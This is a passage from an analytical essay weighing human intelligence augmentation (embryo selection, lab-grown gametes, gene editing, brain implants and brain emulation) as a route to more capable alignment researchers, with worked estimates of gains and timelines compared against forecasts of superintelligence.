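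Embryo selection applies such scores during in vitro fertilisation (IVF). The clinic fertilises several eggs, reads the DNA of a few cells from each embryo, and implants an embryo with a high score. Selection doesn't change the DNA, so the child's score can't exceed the highest that chance produced in that batch.

### The gain from the best of several embryos

Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, define the gain as the difference between the top-scoring embryo and the average of the batch. The average is the right comparison because parents who choose without a score get an average embryo on average. Under their model, the expected gain is:

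gain = σ × r × √½ × m(n)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the trait (15 points for IQ), and r is the correlation between score and trait. The factor √½ appears because the embryos are siblings, and only half of the genetic variance in a population lies within families. The last factor, m(n), is the average value of the highest of n random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

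For ten embryos and a score that explains 5 per cent of the variance:

- Across the population, predicted IQ has a standard deviation of 15 × √0.05, or 3.35 points.
- Among siblings this shrinks to 3.35 × √½, or 2.37 points.
- The best of ten is 1.54 standard deviations above average, so the gain is 2.37 × 1.54, or about 3.7 points.

| Variance the score explains | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
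|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8 points | 3.7 points | 5.9 points |
| 19% | 5.4 points | 7.1 points | 11.6 points |
| 33% | 7.1 points | 9.4 points | 15.3 points |
| 50% | 8.7 points | 11.5 points | 18.8 points |

Each additional embryo adds less to the expected gain. Karavani and colleagues estimate that selecting from 1,000 embryos gives only 1.7 times the gain of selecting from ten. That figure comes from an approximation. The exact calculation gives 2.1 times, which is still a small increase for 990 extra embryos. A more accurate score helps more, since quadrupling the variance it explains doubles the gain.

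They tested the model with the best genetic score they could build in 2019, which explained 4.3 per cent of the variance in cognitive ability in a sample of 919 young Greek men. They paired the men's genomes at random and simulated embryos for each pair. Choosing the top-scoring embryo from ten gave a gain of about 3 IQ points over the average embryo. The gain was about 2.5 points with five embryos, the typical yield of an IVF cycle.

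### What reduces the gain

Some embryos in a batch of ten are often unusable. About 35 per cent of embryos have the wrong number of chromosomes when the mother is 35, and 60 per cent when she is 40. If only four of the ten are usable, the gain in the worked example falls from 3.7 points to 2.4. The best of those four may also fail to implant.

Polygenic scores predict differences within families less well than differences across a population. Parents provide a home as well as genes, so a variant can be associated with high test results partly because parents who carry it raise their children differently. Siblings share that home, so this part of the association doesn't help tell them apart. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* (2026) adds that genetically similar people tend to live in the same regions and in similar social circumstances, and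 the effects of those surroundings can be wrongly counted as genetic in the scores. Scores built mainly from people of European ancestry are also less accurate for people of other ancestries.

Parents usually care about more than intelligence. Selecting for several unrelated traits with equal weight divides the gain in each by the square root of the number of traits, so selecting for four halves the gain in each. In the interview *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, Jonathan Anomaly of the embryo-testing company Herasight explains why most parents do not simply choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ.

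The result for one child is also very uncertain. Karavani and colleagues work through a favourable case, in which the score explains 15 per cent of the variance and, together with the parents' own abilities, captures everything genes contribute. The best of ten embryos would have an expected IQ of about 106, with a 95 per cent range of 88 to 125. The child would have roughly a one in four chance of ending up below 100.

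The researchers checked the formula against the heights of grown-up children in 28 large families, asking what would have happened if the parents had chosen by score. The child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only seven families, and was shorter than the family average in five. The average gain still matched the formula.

### Why the published estimates differ

*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) estimates a gain of 11.5 IQ points from selecting the best of ten embryos, nearly four times the 2019 estimate. It assumes that predicted IQ has a standard deviation of 7.5 points among sibling embryos. By the formula above, that requires a score that explains half of all the variance in IQ, which in effect means capturing all the additive effects of genetic variants. Karavani and colleagues based their 2019 estimate on an existing score.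 This difference accounts for nearly all of the gap between the two estimates, so the 2014 figure is best read as a ceiling. Even with that ceiling, Shulman and Bostrom expected the impact over 50 years to be significant but "likely not drastic".

Other estimates of the maximum gain are lower. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, counts only the common variants that standard genetic tests read. If these explain a third of the variance in intelligence, selecting the best of ten embryos gains at most 9 IQ points. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, written by a geneticist, puts the upper bound at about 6 points, which in the formula corresponds to a genetic score that explains about 14 per cent of the variance. Whether 6 or 9 is the better estimate depends mostly on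 how much of the association between the variants and intelligence remains when researchers compare siblings.

### The company claims of 2025 and 2026

Companies now claim gains well above the 2019 estimate. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* (2025), whose author declares conflicts of interest, reports that Herasight claims a gain of 6 to 9 points. A score that explained 20 per cent of the variance would give 5.5 points with five embryos and 8.9 with twenty, so Herasight is in effect claiming that such a score exists.

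In September 2026 a competitor, Nucleus Genomics, announced that its new model could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) explains, using the company's white paper, that 14.3 points is the expected gap between the highest and lowest of ten embryos. The gain over an average embryo is half that, about 7 points, or about 5 points if parents choose from five embryos.

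Nucleus says its score accounts for about 19 per cent of the variance in underlying ability between siblings, and the formula does convert that to 7.1 points. It is harder to say whether the 19 per cent is right. The company tested the score on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry in the UK Biobank, a large British health study, using a test of verbal and numerical reasoning that takes a few minutes. Such a short test measures ability imperfectly, so the company adjusted the result upwards. If the test's reliability is 0.6 (an illustrative figure, but close to what retesting has found), 19 per cent of the variance in underlying ability corresponds to about 11 per cent of the variance in test results. The adjustment is standard and suits the purpose, because parents care about ability rather than test results, but it assumes that the errors in the test are random.

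Karavani and colleagues expected that doubling the gain to about 7 points would take genetic data from about ten million people. Nucleus claims to have reached that gain with data from about 500,000. Better statistical methods could explain some of the difference. Karavani and colleagues anticipated such methods in their 2019 paper, as well as the use of related traits such as education. Researchers with no stake in the company still need to test the score on families they choose themselves before anyone relies on the figure.

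A week before the launch, the National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's own regulator, recommended that Nucleus stop implying that it can accurately tell which embryo will be the smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal. The regulator and the white paper could both be right, because a score can raise the average and still be bad at predicting who will rank highest, as the families in the height study showed.

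Doctors' organisations remain sceptical of polygenic embryo screening. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that it "should not be used clinically at this time". *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, notes that most of the data come from modelling, and *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* (2026) confirms that the test is not part of standard care.

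One of the few studies of real embryos, *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing* (2026), compared the embryo that a breast cancer risk score would pick with the one that ordinary quality grading would pick. The two typically differed by only 10 to 12 points in score ranking. This result doesn't carry over directly to intelligence, but it suggests that selecting among a handful of real embryos makes less difference than it does in a model's best cases.

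People can buy the test anyway. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026) describes a patient who paid Nucleus about $10,000.

### What selected children could add

The first known birth after polygenic screening was in 2020. None of the children selected this way is an adult yet, so every figure above is inferred from people who were not selected. A proper test of the effects in adults will not be possible until the 2040s.

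A small rise in average IQ causes a proportionally larger rise in the number of people with exceptionally high IQs. About 135 in every 100,000 people have an IQ above 145. Among selected children, that number would be about 565 if the 7-point gain is real, or about 295 if the gain is 3.7 points. Steve Hsu, a co-founder of the testing company Genomic Prediction, has used similar reasoning as a sales pitch. Live Science quotes him imagining a test that triples a child's chance of admission to MIT.

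So if parents selected 100,000 embryos this year (an illustrative number, far above current use of the test), the world might gain about 430 people above that threshold. They would start research in the mid-2050s, and only a few would choose to work on alignment.

### Repeated selection in laboratory-grown cells

Selecting embryos once has a limited effect because each batch contains only the genetic combinations two parents can produce. Breeders get much larger changes by selecting again in every generation. Shulman and Bostrom proposed doing this in a laboratory. A technician would select the best embryos, take stem cells from them, turn those cells into eggs and sperm, and combine these to make new embryos. If each round took six months, five generations would take two and a half years instead of more than a century.

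Their paper puts the gain from five rounds of choosing the best of ten at less than 65 points, and from ten rounds at less than 130, assuming a nearly perfect score. With a score that explains 5 per cent of the variance, five rounds could add at most about 18 points (five times 3.7), and with one that explains 19 per cent, about 36. The true gains would be lower, because selection uses up the variation it depends on. Scores also become less reliable as selection continues, because a score learned from ordinary people may not be accurate for someone with a combination of variants that no ordinary person has had.

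Scientists have completed the hardest biological step in mice. In 2016 a team led by Katsuhiko Hayashi grew eggs entirely in the laboratory from mouse stem cells, including stem cells made from adult tail skin, and the eggs produced fertile pups. In 2023 Hayashi's group made eggs from the cells of male mice, though only seven of 630 embryos became pups. Using these methods to select for a trait over several rounds remains a proposal, even in mice.

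Human cells have proved harder. Mitinori Saitou's group in Kyoto has turned human stem cells into early precursors of eggs and sperm, but these had not matured into working eggs by 2025. That year, researchers at Oregon Health & Science University put the nuclei of skin cells into donated eggs and made the eggs discard half of the chromosomes. About 9 per cent of the fertilised eggs developed for six days, and all of them had abnormal chromosomes. The method also uses up one donated egg for each new one, so it would not supply the many eggs that repeated selection needs. Karavani and colleagues judged in 2019 that eggs from stem cells were "not close to implementation" for human reproduction, and researchers have since made more progress with precursors than with eggs.

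Cells also pick up mutations and chemical changes while they grow in a dish, and each round would add more. A clinic would have to show that children made this way are healthy, which would itself take years. Suppose, as an optimistic illustration, that the method became safe for people in 2035. After five rounds, a pregnancy, and 27 years of growing up and education, it would produce its first researchers in about 2065.

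### Editing embryos

Editing changes DNA directly, so in principle it could put helpful variants into an embryo whose parents carry none of them. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The edits did not match the natural variant he meant to copy, and they seem to have reached only some of the girls' cells. In 2020 researchers at Columbia University found that cutting a chromosome at a single site in human embryos often caused the loss of part or all of that chromosome. Newer tools change one DNA letter without cutting through both strands, which reduces this risk.

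Raising intelligence through embryo editing would require many edits at once. Suppose that 100 edits each add 0.2 IQ points, for a total of 20. Association studies usually identify a stretch of DNA that people inherit as a unit, and any of dozens of variants in it may be the one that affects intelligence. If researchers choose the right variant one time in five, the 100 edits add only 4 points. And if each edit has a 1 per cent chance of causing unintended damage, only 37 per cent of embryos escape damage. These figures are illustrative, but they show why knowing which variants to edit matters as much as having a better editing tool.

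In 2023 the company eGenesis reported pigs with 69 genetic edits, intended to make their kidneys suitable for transplant, and one monkey lived for about two years with such a kidney. Of those edits, 59 disabled copies of the same viral sequence, which is much simpler than making 59 different changes. The company edited cells in a dish, kept those with the intended edits and cloned pigs from them. There is no accepted way to clone people from edited cells.

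Anomaly has said that making many edits at once "may be quite a few years away", according to SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*. His company sells embryo selection, so he has a reason to play down editing, but the technical record supports him. If clinics could safely make many edits at once by 2035, an assumption as generous as the one for laboratory-grown eggs, the first edited researchers would start work in the early 2060s.

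### Editing adults

Editing genes in the brains of existing researchers would remove the wait for children to grow up, but it has the least evidence behind it of any genetic route.

Doctors have used gene editing to treat diseases with one well-understood cause. Regulators first approved a CRISPR treatment, for sickle-cell disease, in late 2023, eleven years after scientists first described CRISPR as an editing tool. Doctors take blood-forming cells out of the patient, edit them and put them back. In 2025 a team in Philadelphia treated a baby with an editor made to correct his particular mutation, delivering it to his liver.

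The liver readily takes up injected particles, but a barrier keeps most of them out of the brain, and nobody can take neurons out and put them back. Surgeons can inject a gene therapy straight into the brain, and American regulators approved one in 2024 for a rare childhood disease. That therapy supplies a working copy of one gene to a small region, which is very different from changing hundreds of variants in billions of neurons.

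Even perfect delivery might achieve little. Many of the variants associated with intelligence probably act while the brain is forming, and changing one at age 35 can't rebuild connections that formed before birth. One experiment in mice is slightly encouraging. In 1999 Joe Tsien's group at Princeton added extra copies of one receptor gene, and the mice learned and remembered better on several tests. But the researchers made that change before birth, and better memory in mice is weak evidence about human research ability.

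No one has measured an effect that could be used to project a date. A treatment that changes one gene in cells that can be removed from the body took eleven years. The 2040s would therefore be early for a treatment that changes many genes in the brain, even assuming researchers find targets that still matter in adults.

### Brain implants

An implant records the electrical activity of neurons, stimulates them, or both. The most successful devices restore a lost sense or movement. More than a million people have received cochlear implants, which turn sound into pulses on the hearing nerve, and deep brain stimulation relieves the tremor of Parkinson's disease.

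Implants that record brain activity have improved quickly. In 2023 a Stanford team decoded the attempted speech of a woman with motor neurone disease at 62 words a minute, with about one word in four wrong. The next year a team at the University of California, Davis, reported that a man could converse through an implant at about 32 words a minute, with 97.5 per cent of words correct. Healthy people speak at about 150 words a minute, so these devices only partly restore an ability that most people already have.

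Researchers have run a few experiments to improve thinking. In 2018 Youssef Ezzyat, Michael Kahana and colleagues worked with 25 epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The system stimulated one area whenever brain activity suggested that the patient was about to forget a word, and recall improved by about 15 per cent. Other studies have found that stimulating nearby areas makes memory worse. The result is relevant because it concerns a mental ability, but remembering lists of words is very different from having a good research idea, and many of these patients already had memory problems.

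People who expect more from augmentation often argue that implants would speed up the exchange of information between brain and computer. Bostrom answers in *Superintelligence* that the eyes already send the brain about ten million bits a second, and that the hard part is extracting meaning from the data. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of Caltech later estimated that people take in about a billion bits a second through their senses but act on only about ten, whether typing, talking or playing a video game. A faster connection would therefore add capacity where there is already plenty.

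For example, if an implant put a chess position into an amateur's head instantly, he would still have to work out a move, and he would choose the same poor one as he would from looking at the board. An implant that connected him to a chess program would give him good moves, but the skill would be the program's, and he could get the same moves from a screen.

Faster communication would save some time. If a researcher spends 20 per cent of a project getting information into and out of a computer (an illustrative share) and an implant cuts that time to zero, the project goes 1.25 times as fast.

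To improve reasoning itself, a device would have to do something like extend a person's working memory. To do that, it would have to read and write thoughts in the form the neurons use, which differs from person to person and which nobody can yet decode in general. The implant that Neuralink first placed in a person in 2024 has 1,024 electrodes, or about one for every 84 million of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons.

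Progress from a first trial to a useful device has been slow. The BrainGate programme, which led to both speech devices, gave its first volunteer an implant in 2004, and accurate speech took another 20 years. At the same pace, a way to improve reasoning discovered in 2026 would become useful in about 2046.

### Brain emulation

Emulation would produce a working researcher by copying the brain of an existing one. This requires scanning the brain's structure in enough detail, turning that structure into equations that behave as the neurons did, and running the equations on a computer.

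Computing looks like the smallest obstacle. By the per-neuron estimates used earlier for evolution's computation, emulating 86 billion neurons takes about 10^14 FLOP/s with a simple model and about 10^21 with a very detailed one. A one-gigawatt data centre can deliver roughly the larger figure, so one emulation of the detailed version would be expensive but possible.

Scanning has advanced furthest in the fruit fly. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of an adult fly's whole brain, with about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Researchers had cut the brain into thousands of slices and imaged each with an electron microscope. Software traced the neurons through the images, and people corrected its mistakes, which took about 33 person-years. At the same rate per neuron, a human brain would need 20 million person-years of correction. Better software can greatly reduce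 this work, and will have to before anyone can map a human brain.

The same year, Philip Shiu and colleagues built a working model from the fly's wiring. Every neuron in it follows the same simple rule, adding up incoming signals and firing when the total passes a threshold. When they activated the neurons that taste sugar, the model correctly predicted which others would respond, including those that extend the fly's feeding tube. The result is impressive for such a crude model and suggests that wiring determines a good deal of behaviour. But the model doesn't learn, has no hormones and reproduces only a few of a fly's behaviours.

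An older case shows that a wiring map isn't enough to simulate a nervous system. Scientists published the wiring of the nematode *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in 1986. Forty years later, nobody has a simulation that reproduces everything the worm does. The map shows which neurons connect, but it gives little information about how strong each connection is or how it changes with experience.

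Researchers have mapped only fragments of mammal brains. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about one five-hundredth of the volume of a mouse brain, containing about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. The team had first recorded the activity of some 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos, so modellers can compare the tissue's activity with its wiring. Later that year the Allen Institute and Japanese partners simulated a mouse's entire cortex, with nearly ten million neurons, on the supercomputer Fugaku. They filled in most of the wiring from averages, so the simulation is not a copy of any particular mouse's cortex and has none of a mouse's memories.

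In 2024, researchers at Harvard and Google mapped a cubic millimetre of human cortex, and the data took up 1.4 million gigabytes. A whole brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so at that rate its map would take up around 1.7 trillion gigabytes.

The growth of complete wiring maps gives a rough date for mapping a human brain. Maps grew from 302 neurons in 1986 to 139,000 in 2024, or 2.7 orders of magnitude in 38 years. The human brain is another 5.8 orders of magnitude larger, so at that pace its map would be finished in about 2107. But the pace has picked up. A map of 25,000 fly neurons came out in 2020, and extrapolating from the growth between 2020 and 2024 gives a human map in about 2055. Both dates are for wiring alone, and a project with a much larger budget could finish sooner.

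Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, and fewer than 5,000 even counting neighbouring fields. They think one more person can therefore make a real difference. The field's small size also makes its present pace a poor guide to what a serious effort could do, since no government or company has tried one on the scale of a large AI laboratory.

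If emulation worked, it would add more than any other route. A computer could run many copies of the best living alignment researchers, and run them faster than real time if the hardware allowed. Partial success would be less useful. A model that produced plausible brain activity but lost the person's memories or judgement would be a neuroscience experiment that couldn't do the researcher's work.

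### The routes compared

The dates below are the earliest that each route could supply working researchers if its missing steps went well. They are not the most likely dates.

| Route | Effect shown so far | Possible effect | Earliest useful date | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | None measured in selected children; about 2.5 to 7 IQ points inferred from other people | 11.5 points from the best of ten with a near-perfect score | 2054 | How well scores predict differences between siblings |
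| Repeated selection in laboratory-grown cells | Mouse pups from laboratory-grown eggs | Under 65 points after five rounds | About 2065 | Whether human eggs and sperm can be grown safely |
| Editing embryos | Single-gene edits in children; 69 edits in pigs | 20 points from 100 correct edits (illustrative) | Early 2060s | Which variants cause the differences |
| Editing adults | Treatment of single-gene diseases in blood and liver | Unknown | 2040s | Whether changing genes in an adult brain has any effect |
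| Brain implants | Restored speech; about 15% better word recall in patients | Somewhat faster work; unknown for reasoning | About 2046 | Whether any device can improve reasoning |
| Brain emulation | A simple working model of a fly's brain | Many fast copies of an expert | About 2055 | How much detail a faithful copy needs |

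## Deciding how much weight human augmentation deserves

Even the most optimistic dates for augmentation fall in the 2040s or later, while many forecasters expect superintelligence much sooner. Whether this timing rules augmentation out depends on what its supporters want it for. Some hope that more capable people would make superintelligent AI unnecessary. Others want people to keep up with AI by connecting their brains to it. Still others want to halt AI so that more capable people have time to solve alignment. Writers often treat these hopes as one, although each depends on different assumptions.

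### Abler people instead of superintelligent AI

The blogger tsvibt (2025) writes in *HIA and X-risk part 1* that "human intelligence can replace hypothetical AGI". (HIA stands for human intelligence amplification, and X-risk for existential risk.) People mostly justify building AGI with the cures, inventions and cheap goods it could bring. If millions of geniuses were already supplying these, there would be much less reason to risk building it. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument in *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, on their book's website.

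Human augmentation works only if enough augmented people exist before superintelligence does. If a 7-point gain from embryo selection adds about 430 people with an IQ above 145 for every 100,000 children, adding a million such people would take about 230 million selected children, or nearly two years of births worldwide. A 30-point gain would reduce that to about 6 million children, but it would need a much stronger method. Either way, the children would need a little over 25 years to grow up and train, while a developer can copy a trained model as soon as there are chips to run it. Brain emulation is the exception, because a developer could copy an emulated researcher too.

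For human augmentation to remove the incentive to build superintelligence, the people building AI would also have to want only what human work could supply. But a company or government that wants to outdo its rivals would still gain by giving its augmented staff a superintelligence. Abundance would therefore weaken the public case for building one without removing the competitive incentive.

### Keeping pace by merging with AI

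The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), predicts that people will merge with AI by connecting their brains to virtual neurons in the cloud. He expects us to "enhance our cognition quickly enough to adapt". But according to the book's jacket, superintelligent AI will arrive in the 2030s and the direct connection in 2045. If those dates are right, people would live alongside a superintelligence for 5 to 15 years before they could merge with it, so it would have to be safe from the start.

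*Musk Says To Control AI Humans Need To Merge With It*, from HotHardware, quotes Elon Musk, a co-founder of the implant company Neuralink, as saying "If you can't beat it, join it". Axios' *Elon Musk* quotes him describing the long-term aim as symbiosis with AI and a "democratization of intelligence". In a 2024 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, he reasoned that if an AI can communicate at terabits a second and a person at a few bits a second, "it's like talking to a tree". He thought implants might reach a megabit a second in about five years, which would still be a million times slower than an AI communicating at a terabit a second.

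A faster connection also helps only if the person has something to contribute. Suppose an AI gets 99 per cent of yes-or-no decisions right, a person gets 80 per cent right, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the AI is right about 25 times as often as the person. The pair gets 80 per cent right if the person always has the last word, and 99 per cent, the same as the AI alone, if the person always defers. To improve on the AI's result, the person has to recognise which disagreements come from the AI's mistakes, and a faster connection doesn't provide that ability.

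Musk suggests that humans could instead be a "source of will". He points out that the limbic system produces basic wants, and that the cortex, the much smarter thinking part of the brain, works largely to satisfy them. An AI might serve people in the same way. But the cortex and the limbic system evolved together, and nobody knows how to make a superintelligence serve a person's wants as reliably. An AI that did so would already be aligned. Connecting a brain to an unaligned AI would give the AI a direct way to influence the person it was supposed to serve.

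A brain implant might help with alignment by giving developers richer information about what people want. But the wearer's reactions would reflect only what the wearer understands, so training would still reward whatever looked good to them. A company whose AI waits for human approval would also be at a competitive disadvantage, because it will act more slowly than a rival whose AI doesn't wait. The delay would get worse if the company made a thousand copies of the AI, since it can't copy the person who has to approve their actions.

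### Halting AI until abler people solve alignment

In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that augmentation is "not a plan that can run alongside AI development". They want to shut down frontier AI development first, then give augmented researchers years or decades to work on alignment.

One argument for human augmentation is that today's researchers can't reliably tell when they have solved alignment, just as alchemists often felt sure they could make gold. Scientists usually discover such mistakes by failing, but a failure with superintelligence might kill everyone. Einstein worked out general relativity from a small amount of evidence, and people one or two steps beyond him might learn to notice their own rationalisations and expect a design to work only when it actually would.

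The augmentation plan requires a long halt, a powerful method of augmentation, and augmented people who keep good values. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million has Einstein's ability, and that this ability follows the same bell curve as IQ. Raising the average by 7 points would increase that to nine in a million, and raising it by 30 points would increase it to about three in a thousand. These figures are rough, because IQ tests can't measure people at that level and great science takes more than a high IQ. Still, ordinary embryo selection would produce very few of the people Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. Their plan would need something like repeated selection, extensive editing or emulation, and they call it "very uncertain" whether it would work.

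### Whether augmentation could arrive in time

Suppose that augmentation takes T years to supply researchers, that superintelligence has a median wait of S years with the same chance of arriving in each year, and that a halt rules it out for the first d years. For any halt shorter than T:

chance that superintelligence has not come first = 2^(−(T − d)/S)

This example assumes that augmentation takes 25 years, slightly less than a newly selected embryo would need to grow up and finish a doctorate. Without a halt, the chance that the wait lasts longer than that is about 18 per cent if the median wait is 10 years and 56 per cent if it is 30.

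| Median wait for superintelligence | No halt | 10-year halt | 20-year halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.3% | 3% | 31% |
| 10 years | 18% | 35% | 71% |
| 30 years | 56% | 71% | 89% |

For someone who shares Irving's or Christiano's short AI timelines, augmentation is nearly worthless without a decades-long halt. The experts the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed could take it seriously even without a halt, because their answers imply about a 60 per cent chance that AGI won't exist by 2050.

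Uncertainty about when superintelligence will arrive strengthens the case for augmentation. Someone who considers a median wait of 3 years and one of 30 equally plausible has an overall median of about 8 years, but still a 28 per cent probability that superintelligence takes more than 25 years. Almost all of that probability comes from the 30-year forecast.

Twenty-five years may be too optimistic. In the discussion of *HIA and X-risk part 2*, a companion essay of arguments against augmentation, one commenter guessed about 50 years, expecting a lightly modified generation to reach adulthood in good health before anyone made larger changes. If the median wait for superintelligence is 10 years, that lowers the chance that augmentation arrives first from 18 per cent to 3. Another comment suggested that $200 million to $1 billion might make a strong genetic method technically ready in 5 to 10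 years, though the children would still have to grow up.

Augmented researchers also need time to do the work. If they need ten years after the first 25, the chances without a halt fall to 9 per cent for a median of 10 years and 45 per cent for a median of 30. A halt of 35 years would cover the whole period, but it would also give ordinary researchers 35 more years. Their chance of solving alignment in that time without augmentation is 70 per cent if their median wait is 20 years, but only 22 per cent if it is 100. Augmentation therefore improves the odds most if, as Yudkowsky and Soares think, the problem is far beyond today's researchers.

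### Whether abler people would speed up dangerous AI

Many augmented people might choose to work on making AI more capable. *HIA and X-risk part 2* argues that augmentation speeds up whatever work depends most on difficult ideas. This includes exploratory research into new AI methods, which is hard to regulate because people can do it on ordinary computers. Passing laws against dangerous AI depends more on explanation and negotiation, so it would gain less. Alignment might also gain less than capability research, because it has fewer useful experiments to run and more of its ideas have to be worked out one after another.

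In reply, tsvibt argues that good outcomes take more understanding than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Alignment researchers also benefit more than capability researchers from being able to think a problem through beforehand, because people may get only one try at aligning a superintelligence.

He also applies the reversal test. Few people believe that making everyone less intelligent would reduce the danger from AI. It would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly the safest, so raising it probably helps. The companion essay suggests it might not be a coincidence, because laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are and might not cope with a sudden change.

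Augmentation, like AI help with research, improves the odds only if alignment gains more from it than capability research does. That is plausible during an enforced halt that bans capability research but allows alignment research. Without a halt, the money and status that already draw able people to AI companies would probably draw augmented people too.

### Intelligence, wisdom and values

The companion essay also compares augmentation to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control. One commenter argued that millions of people probably have an IQ above 145 but almost none of them work on the risks of AI, so high intelligence alone evidently doesn't lead people to the problem.

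Tsvibt answers that judgement and wisdom are difficult mental tasks, so more intelligence should help with them. That is partly right, but clinics can select only for what tests can measure, and no test measures wisdom nearly as well as IQ tests measure reasoning.

A commenter on *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* points out that nobody knows how to greatly increase an AI's intelligence while keeping its values the same, and thinks this applies to humans as well. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that modestly augmented people would have essentially the same brains and emotions as everyone else. They would start with visibly altruistic people, augment them slowly, and have them work in well-designed institutions. They admit that such a group might still try to seize power.

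This is a reasonable answer for adults, whose behaviour others can observe beforehand. It doesn't work for embryos, because nobody can tell whether an embryo will grow up to be altruistic. This safeguard is therefore weakest for the genetic methods most likely to produce large gains.

### Safety, consent and access

Unlike an adult who volunteers for an implant, an embryo can't consent to editing or selection. A harmful edit could affect a child for life and pass to the next generation. The children would also be free not to work on alignment when they grew up, so anyone relying on them would have to either accept that most will do something else or pressure them in a way that would be hard to defend.

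Yudkowsky and Soares say such concerns have to be weighed against human extinction. But the threat of extinction justifies a risk to children only to the extent that taking the risk makes extinction less likely. If augmented researchers would almost certainly arrive too late, this argument for accepting the risk is weak.

Musk would begin with people who have serious injuries, because they have the most to gain from a risky device. He would consider implants for healthy people only after thousands of patients had used them for years with minimal risk. This order is sensible, but it would delay the augmentation of healthy people by years.

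Unequal access to augmentation could be dangerous as well as unfair, because a small augmented group could use its advantage to escape regulation. Tsvibt hopes that wide access would instead strengthen the majority who want dangerous AI controlled. The companion essay also assumes open access, on the grounds that restricting augmentation to good people is largely infeasible and ethically fraught. It warns that the first augmented people might still form a close community, share the same mistakes, and receive too much trust from everyone else. Open access also conflicts with Yudkowsky and Soares's safeguard of choosing altruistic people to augment.

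### Whether emulation research would produce AI first

Bostrom objects that work on emulation may first yield neuromorphic AI, which borrows methods from the brain without copying any particular person. Such an AI might be very capable but have nothing like human values. Even if emulation came first, people would probably still build superintelligent AI later and face a second dangerous transition. According to *Superintelligence 27*, he thinks emulation would probably lower the risk of the first transition, but that its effect on the total risk is unclear.

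Suppose going straight to AI carries a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe. If emulation carries a 10 per cent risk and lowers the risk of the later move to AI to 20 per cent, the total risk is 28 per cent, which is slightly better. But if trying to build emulations has an even chance of producing brain-like AI first, and brain-like AI carries a 40 per cent risk, the total rises to 34 per cent. Promoting emulation looks better to someone who doubts that people can control AI by other means, worries little about brain-like AI, and expects emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time.

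*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that researchers are very unlikely to go from no emulation to a complete one in one step. They will first learn to reproduce parts of what makes a brain intelligent, and AI companies could use those parts long before anyone had emulated a person. Using machine learning to fill the gaps would make the system more capable but less human. Keeping the whole project secret until it succeeded would be very hard.

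The essay accepts that some work may be safe, such as mapping the brain's wiring without trying to discover how it learns. It also accepts that few ideas seem to have passed from neuroscience to AI so far, so the danger is a prediction about more successful research. That danger would be greatest if Byrnes is right that the cortex runs one fairly simple learning algorithm. Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding, is already looking for such an algorithm. If language models reach superintelligence first, partial emulations will make little difference to when it arrives.

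### The case for modest investment

Augmentation can be worth some money even if it will probably fail. Suppose that a billion dollars would raise the chance of having a strong method ready in 25 years from 20 to 25 per cent, and that augmented researchers would then have an even chance of solving alignment within ten years. If the median wait is 10 years for superintelligence and 20 years for ordinary research to solve alignment, there is about a 2.6 per cent chance that neither will have happened after 35 years. The money would then raise the chance of a good outcome by about 0.07 percentage points. If an unaligned superintelligence would kill 8 billion people, the money would save about 5 million lives in expectation.

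Almost any project looks worthwhile when someone multiplies a small chance by 8 billion lives, so it is more useful to compare augmentation with other ways to spend the money. On these figures, augmentation would be the worse choice if spending a billion dollars directly on alignment raised the chance of success by even a tenth of a percentage point.

This comparison leaves out some advantages of augmentation. Many of the people who could work on it are biologists and neuroscientists who would not otherwise work on alignment. The research may also restore speech or treat disease, whatever happens with AI. More capable people could help with treaties as well as technical work. If governments did agree to a long halt, earlier research would save time that extra funding could not easily make up later, because children take just as long to grow up whatever the budget.

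Carlsmith's essay *Paths and waystations in AI safety* treats enhanced human labour as one possible milestone, alongside global pauses and automated alignment researchers. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise recommend investing in several approaches. These views support funding augmentation as a hedge, but give no reason to slow other safety work while waiting for it.

### What evidence should change its share

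The share of effort that goes to human augmentation should depend first on whether augmented researchers would be ready before superintelligence arrives. If the median forecast puts superintelligence N years away, the chance that they will be ready in time halves with every N years they take. That chance should then be multiplied by the chance that augmentation works and the chance that alignment will still need solving. Given the short forecasts of late 2026 and no treaty limiting AI development, augmentation should get a small share.

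The best reason to give human augmentation more weight would be a binding treaty with inspections that governments expected to keep for decades. Forecasts of the time to superintelligence should also lengthen if developers made several more large increases in computing power and AI's general ability hardly improved. Either change would favour even the slow genetic methods.

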